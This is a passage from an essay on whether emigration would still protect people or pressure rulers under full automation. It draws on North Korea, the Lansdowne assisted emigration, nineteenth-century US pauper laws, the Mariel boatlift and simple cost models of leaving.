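North Korea also exploits its people's labor heavily. It forces prisoners to work and sends soldiers and students to farms and building sites. It has sent tens of thousands of workers to China, Russia and elsewhere and kept much of their pay. The UN Security Council told member states in 2017 to send these workers home. The state usually makes sure they leave family behind, so it can tolerate people crossing the border when it earns money from them and expects them back. Because labor is one of its motives for keeping people in, North Korea can't show what a ruler would do if nobody's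 work had any value. The famine suggests its other motives are strong.

A ruler who needs no workers may still want to rule over people for its own sake. North Korean propaganda, for example, presents the leader as the father of the nation, and he looks foolish when his people flee. Automation wouldn't weaken this motive, but how many people the ruler tried to keep would depend on what he wanted. A ruler who likes applause needs only enough people to fill a stadium and can let everyone else emigrate, while one who believes that the whole nation belongs to a cause may regard each departure as a desertion.

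A ruler's wish for sincere admiration could in principle give people leverage, because praise means less when it comes from people who can't leave. Such a ruler would have to give them reasons to stay. North Korea's rulers, however, seem to have settled for obedience.

### Could machines make discontent harmless?

Someone who thinks departures would no longer put any pressure on rulers can argue that these costs matter only because discontented people can still threaten a ruler. In October 1989, some members of East Germany's factory militias refused to turn out against the Leipzig marchers. Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that automated police would not refuse. Automated surveillance could also identify protesters before they could organize. An exodus would then embarrass the ruler but could not start a revolution.

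Surveillance alone would not be enough. The Stasi had about 86,000 full-time employees and many more informers, and it knew a good deal about how unhappy people were. One of its members later admitted that the Stasi had feared the people more than the people had reason to fear the Stasi. East Germany's leaders lacked people willing to shoot and an ally willing to help. For the reply to work, machines would have to replace the people who use force as well as the informers.

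A ruler who relied on police machines would need them to obey nobody else. A general, minister or engineer who controlled the machines could use them to seize power, and might see mass flight as a sign that the ruler was weak. Departures could therefore still influence a ruler who no longer feared the public, but only through a few dozen insiders, who might want very different things from the people leaving.

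The reply also depends on reliable police machines arriving no later than machines that can do everyone's job. If they came later, many people would for a time have no economic value while the ruler still depended on human officers, some of whose relatives would be trying to leave. Departures might then be as dangerous to the ruler as they were in 1989. If the police machines came first, people could lose the power to frighten their rulers while their work was still worth something.

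If all these assumptions held, p would fall to almost nothing, and the ruler would lose one reason to let people go, which is to get rid of troublemakers. The same machines could guard the border cheaply, so k would fall too. In the game with a closed border, the ruler keeps people in as long as L is greater than k. Suppose a citizen's work is worth nothing and the ruler's pride in having one more subject is worth 0.02. The ruler opens the border if guarding that citizen costs 0.2, but keeps it shut if machines cut the cost to 0.01.

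## Who would take people whose work is not needed?

Anyone who leaves a country has to enter another one, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not include a right to settle abroad. Many emigrants now get in because an employer in the host country wants to hire them. Under full automation, neither the host country nor their own ruler would need their work. An unemployed resident who costs her own government money would also cost a host government money, so in the game between citizen and government, E (what she gets by leaving) could fall along with L (what the government gains if she stays).

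A worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one today usually produces much more than before, so the host, the migrant and her relatives at home can all gain. If machines did all the work in both countries, her move would produce nothing extra. Her old government would save the cost of supporting her, the new one would take on a similar cost, and somebody would have to pay for the journey. Even if the old government shared its saving with the host, both could gain only if

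v + (cost of support at home) > (cost of support abroad) + (cost of the journey)

where v is what having her there is worth to the host apart from her work. If support cost the same in both places, v alone would have to exceed the price of the journey. But a government that wanted to be rid of her might send her abroad without asking the host.

### Paying the poor to leave

England's Poor Law of 1834 let ratepayers, who had to support the poor of their parish, pay for them to emigrate, according to The Workhouse, a website on the history of poor relief. *Emigration and the New Poor Law* (Howells, 2008) reports that ratepayers paid for 3,069 people from Norfolk to go to North America in 1836.

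*From Famine to Five Points* (Anbinder 2002) gives the clearest calculation, from an estate in Ireland. By 1850, after years of famine, about 3,000 tenants of the Marquis of Lansdowne were living on relief in the workhouse. William Trench, the estate's manager, told Lansdowne that each of them cost at least £5 a year, or £15,000 in all, which the estate had to pay before it could keep any rent. Shipping all of them to America would be a one-time cost of £13,000 to £14,000. Lansdowne immediately wrote a check for £8,000.

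Only about 50 of the tenants in the workhouse turned the offer down. Trench later insisted that he had not put "the slightest pressure" on anyone, but the alternative was to stay in a building where hundreds had died. In 1850 the workhouse held 2,500 people from two of the estate's parishes, and by 1853 it held 14.

The poor rates put Lansdowne, though a landlord and not a ruler, in a similar position to a government that must support people it has no work for. L was negative, so he paid tenants to go. Leaving gave them no bargaining power over how they travelled. Of the 1,700 tenants whom Trench sent to New York, 1,350 received no food for the voyage beyond the ship's ration, a pound of bread or meal a day.

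New York newspapers were appalled by the state in which the tenants arrived. They also complained, with some justification, that many were too old to work. Only 37 percent of a sample of Lansdowne's emigrants were between 17 and 35, compared with 74 percent of other Irish arrivals. The tenants could not get Trench to spend more on supplies, but after the Irish press reprinted the New York stories, he raised his spending from about ninepence per emigrant to about 17 shillings, more than twenty times as much.

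Some of those who paid for others to emigrate chose people who could work. *Emigration and the New Poor Law* argues that the Norfolk parishes helped good laborers emigrate, not people unable to provide for themselves. According to The Workhouse, Britain's official scheme for settling the colonies offered free passages to healthy laborers under 40 and excluded workhouse inmates. Parishes and landlords wanted to save on relief, while the colonies wanted workers, and an able-bodied laborer without a job suited both. Full automation would leave few people whom both sides wanted to see move.

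### How American ports responded

American colonies, and later states, restricted the entry of poor people from the seventeenth century on. Klebaner's *State and Local Immigration Regulation in the United States Before 1882* describes two main methods. A port could make a ship's master sign a bond, promising to repay the public if a passenger later needed support, or it could collect a fixed sum for each passenger, known as head money. For a time New York let masters pay head money instead of signing a bond. It did not allow this in every case, because officials feared that easy terms would encourage foreign governments to "dump their paupers" there.

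Shipowners found ways around these rules. Brokers took over the bonds for as little as ten cents a passenger, and the city often failed to collect on them. Some captains landed passengers at Perth Amboy in New Jersey, which for years had no such requirements. The ports also competed for trade, and Massachusetts relaxed its law in 1852 after immigrants bound for the state began arriving through New York and other ports.

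New York found a better method in 1847, when a new state board began using head money to look after immigrants. Over nearly thirty years it collected almost $11.25 million. The money paid for hospitals, temporary lodging and an employment office, which by 1876 had placed people in more than 400,000 jobs. In effect, healthy immigrants were insuring one another. If a share d of arrivals need help and each of them costs S, everyone has to pay

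d × S

on arrival. A charge of about two dollars was enough in New York because most people soon found work. If nobody could find work, d would be 1, and each immigrant would have to bring the full cost of her own support.

Massachusetts also expelled about 50,000 people between the 1840s and the 1870s, according to the Irish Times' *Why were so many Irish deported from the US*. Some were sent to Europe and others to Canada or elsewhere in the United States. Officials sent many of the Irish to Liverpool, where the authorities did not want them either and shipped them on to Ireland. Irish poor-law officials complained too. In 1859 a Galway newspaper reported that one deported woman would go back to America.

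Hirota (2017), in *10 facts about the origins of American deportation policy*, finds that hostility to the Catholic Irish played a decisive role, alongside the cost of poor relief. In the 1850s, agents of the anti-immigrant Know Nothing party seized Irish-born people, including some naturalized citizens, from almshouses and illegally shipped them to Europe. New York, where immigrants had more political power, did not deport residents for most of the century. Southern states such as Maryland and Louisiana wanted white settlers and did not develop comparable controls.

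In 1876 the Supreme Court struck down the states' passenger laws. New York and Massachusetts then campaigned for a national law, and in 1882 Congress barred paupers, "lunatics" and criminals from landing. The United States had room for millions of immigrants and kept admitting them, but it tried to keep out the few it expected to have to support. Under full automation, that group might include nearly everyone.

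### The Mariel boatlift

In 1980 the Cuban government pushed people out for reasons more political than financial. That April it withdrew its guards from the Peruvian embassy in Havana, and within a day about 10,800 people had crowded in to seek asylum. Fidel Castro then opened the port of Mariel to exiles from Florida who wanted to fetch their relatives. By October, 124,779 Cubans had reached the United States.

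Guerra's *We Are Happy Here* finds that relatives had come for fewer than 40 percent of the emigrants. Officials also made arriving boats carry other passengers, including mentally ill people, elderly dependents and at least 20,000 people who had spent time in prison. Others got out by persuading the police that they were undesirable. Most of them made false or exaggerated confessions to things such as prostitution, homosexuality and black-market trading, which helped to confirm the government's account of the people leaving.

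In a May Day speech, *Our Criminals are Leaving to their Allies in the US*, Castro (1980) said of Cubans who lacked revolutionary spirit, "We do not want them; we do not need them." He said the United States had taken half of Cuba's doctors after the revolution but could no longer choose whom it got.

Cuba still had work for its people, although Castro sounded like a ruler with no use for their labor. Most of the emigrants were 30 or younger, and many were ordinary workers. The government seems to have given up their labor to present everyone who wanted to leave as a criminal or an idler.

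The American government never agreed to the boatlift and, like the Cuban government, wanted to decide who came. President Jimmy Carter threatened to fine people who sailed to Cuba for more passengers and to seize their boats, and he ordered proceedings to exclude the criminals among the arrivals. Vice President Walter Mondale said in *Statement by Vice President Walter F. Mondale on Cuban Refugees* that if Castro wanted to expel people, he should begin with a group of long-held political prisoners, for whom the United States would have aircraft waiting.

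In *The Mariel Cuban Problem*, a report for New York State's prison service, David Clark (1991) explains why the United States nevertheless let nearly everyone in. The government considered a naval blockade, but Cuba would not take the passengers back and no other country had offered to admit them. Turning overcrowded boats around might have killed the people on board.

The Mariel arrivals got a cooler welcome than earlier Cuban emigrants, whom the U.S. government had helped with money and resettlement. Officials did not classify them as refugees, a status that would have entitled them to federal aid. The United States was still suffering from a recession, and officials feared encouraging mass departures from other countries. Immigration History notes that about 25,000 Haitians were arriving in the same period. In June the administration created a program that gave both groups temporary status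 and some assistance.

The immigration service refused to admit about 2,000 of the Cubans because of criminal records or mental illness. David Clark cites estimates that between 1.5 and 4 percent of the arrivals were criminals. Guerra's figure implies that 16 percent were former prisoners, but both can be right because Cuba imprisoned people for acts that were not crimes in the United States. Still, the small group of criminals shaped how Americans saw all the others.

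The United States could not send the excluded Cubans home until Cuba agreed to take them. Cuba agreed to take back about 2,700 people, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1984). In return, the United States would try to speed up visas for as many as 20,000 immigrants a year (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1985). It was willing to admit up to about seven times as many Cubans every year as it was sending back, provided it could choose them.

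Cuba soon suspended the agreement. When the two governments revived it in November 1987, more than 2,000 detained Cubans took over two federal prisons and held them for more than a week. They won a delay and a more thorough review of their cases. Neither country had wanted them, and some had spent years in detention without a sentence.

The Carter administration had negotiated an end to the boatlift in October 1980. A democratic government was asking a communist one to stop letting people leave in this way, a few years after Congress had punished the Soviet Union for restricting emigration. If automation made most emigrants a cost to their host countries, such requests could become common. In the game with a closed border, this foreign pressure would lower k, the cost of keeping people in. For example, if guarding a citizen costs a ruler 0.05 and neighboring countries pay the ruler 0.1 to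 stop her from leaving, the ruler gains 0.05 by keeping the border shut, even if L is zero.

### Hosts that wanted people for other reasons

West Germany took in the pensioners whom East Germany was willing to let leave. They made up most of the people who had permission to settle in West Germany after the Berlin Wall went up, according to German History in Documents and Images. West Germany treated them as its own citizens, and under a 1960 law it calculated their pensions as though they had spent their careers in the West.

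West Germany took in East Germans because it claimed to represent all Germans and did not accept that East Germans belonged to another nation. The burden was modest, since by the late 1960s fewer than 20,000 people a year were moving to a country of about 60 million.

Israel's Law of Return, passed in 1950, gives Jews the right to settle there whatever their age or occupation. About 163,000 Soviet Jews came in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Labor mattered more in this case because Israel wanted educated immigrants for its economy. But it also wanted a larger Jewish population, and it worried that Soviet Jews who settled elsewhere would assimilate. The share of emigrants who went to other countries instead rose from less than 1 percent in 1971 and 1972 to 47 percent in 1976. Israel suggested flying people directly from the Soviet Union so they could not change their destination on the way.

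In both countries v was high for reasons that machines would not affect. Robots that replaced nurses would not make a nation larger in the sense that Israel's founders cared about. But few people have a second country that regards them as its own. A North Korean farmworker has South Korea, while a Turkmen critic of the government would have to hope for such a country.

The Cold War gave some other emigrants a similar advantage. The United States welcomed Cubans for two decades partly because they were fleeing communism, and became less generous when 86,488 of them arrived in a single month. Political reasons that lead a host to admit ten thousand people may be too weak to make it admit another hundred thousand.

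### Would a richer host be more generous?

Researchers have written little about immigration policy under full automation, so most forecasts come from commentators. *The Great American Contraction*, an essay on a business blog, predicts that advanced AI will make population growth a burden. It argues that the United States should shrink its population and admit immigrants only for "singular, irreplaceable talent".

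The exception for talent makes sense only while automation is partial. Once it is complete, the same reasoning would exclude everyone. The case for a smaller population is also weaker than it looks. If output hardly depends on population size, extra residents don't make the economy less productive, though more people share what it produces.

The opposite forecast is that abundance would make countries more willing to admit people. If machines made a country enormously rich, it could support newcomers for a tiny fraction of its income. Residents would also have no jobs left to lose to immigrants, which would remove a common objection to admitting them.

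Which forecast is right depends partly on what newcomers would receive. If a country of 100 million people admitted 10 million more, none of whom worked, it could give each of them either fixed support of 15,000 a year or an equal share of whatever income the state distributes to its citizens.

| | Output of 5 trillion a year | Output of 500 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of fixed support for the newcomers | 3 percent of output | 0.03 percent of output |
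| Fall in each citizen's share if newcomers get an equal share | 9 percent | 9 percent |

A hundredfold increase in output makes it almost free to give newcomers a fixed level of support. But if citizens share their income equally with newcomers, they still give up the same proportion of it, which is a hundred times as much in absolute terms. A rich automated country might therefore be quite willing to house and feed people but very reluctant to make them citizens.

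The Gulf monarchies already distinguish between admitting workers and granting citizenship. The Wire's *Why Anti-Immigrant Policies Worldwide and the Rise of AI Are Not Unrelated* describes a permanent class of guest workers there who earn far more than they could at home but almost never become part of the political community. An automated Gulf state would no longer need these workers, but it would still have the same reason to restrict citizenship.

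There is only limited historical evidence that wealth makes host countries generous. In 1980 the United States was one of the richest countries in the world, and there was only about one Mariel emigrant for every 1,800 residents, yet the government still worried about the cost of treating them as refugees. Money was also not the only objection to immigrants in nineteenth-century Massachusetts, where the Know Nothings would presumably have disliked Irish Catholics even if supporting them had cost nothing. Abundance would also do little for residents worried about crowding, since machines cannot make more land in the places where people most want to live.

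Still, a hundredfold increase in wealth is far outside historical experience, and some voters do want to help people in danger. The most likely result is probably that some countries would admit refugees on fixed support, many would admit relatives of their citizens, and few would offer full membership to strangers.

Demand for immigrants may well rise before full automation, because rich countries are aging and many need nurses, builders and taxpayers. Someone who moves while employers still want her, and then becomes a citizen, could keep the right to live there after her work has lost its value. The years of partial automation may therefore be the easiest time to get a second citizenship.

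### What would make leaving worthwhile?

Lansdowne's tenants had no leverage over him, yet leaving helped many of them a great deal. Ellen Holland, who had probably been in the Kenmare workhouse since 1849, sailed for New York with her three sons in the winter of 1850–51 and became a washerwoman. Within thirty months of landing, she deposited $110 in a savings bank. Her husband and eldest son had died by 1855, but by 1860 her savings had grown to about $201. Anbinder finds that such success was not unusual among the hundreds of Lansdowne tenants who settled in New York.

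How much exit protects a person depends on what she gains by leaving (E), not on what her ruler loses (L), so it can protect her a great deal even when the ruler is glad to see her go. Someone facing prison or starvation would be much better off with a bare living in a safe country.

Holland needed permission to land, passage across the Atlantic and an income when she got there. Nobody had forbidden the tenants to leave during the famine, but almost none of them could afford the fare, and few had relatives in America who could send it. At least 1,000 had died by the end of 1849, before Lansdowne offered to pay. Automation would probably make travel cheaper, but a person with no income might still be unable to afford a ticket. A ruler who wanted that person gone might buy the ticket, but an indifferent ruler might not.

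Income would be harder to replace. Holland earned hers by washing clothes, which a machine would do in an automated city. A person without work would need money from the host or money of her own. Some countries, such as Thailand and Panama, already grant residence to foreign retirees who can show they have enough to live on.

A ruler could in principle keep paying people after they left. Suppose a government spends 15,000 a year on a resident who could live abroad on 10,000. If it sent her the 10,000, it would save 5,000, the host country would pay nothing, and she would be free. But the government could stop paying once she had left, and she would have no way to make it resume. A host country might enforce the arrangement by treaty if it had some leverage over the ruler.

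Savings that she owned herself, held where the ruler could not seize them, would be safer. The Migration Policy Institute reports that many migrants who return home after working abroad lose pension entitlements because they contributed to several systems or cannot transfer their benefits. It recommends giving migrants control over their retirement funds. That control would matter much more to people who could never earn a wage again.

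An emigrant with money and a visa would still be moving from one government that did not need her work to another. Massachusetts deported naturalized citizens, and people who had lived in the United States for 40 years, after they became poor. Leaving would protect her as long as the new country's courts and voters insisted on decent treatment for people who contributed nothing to its economy.
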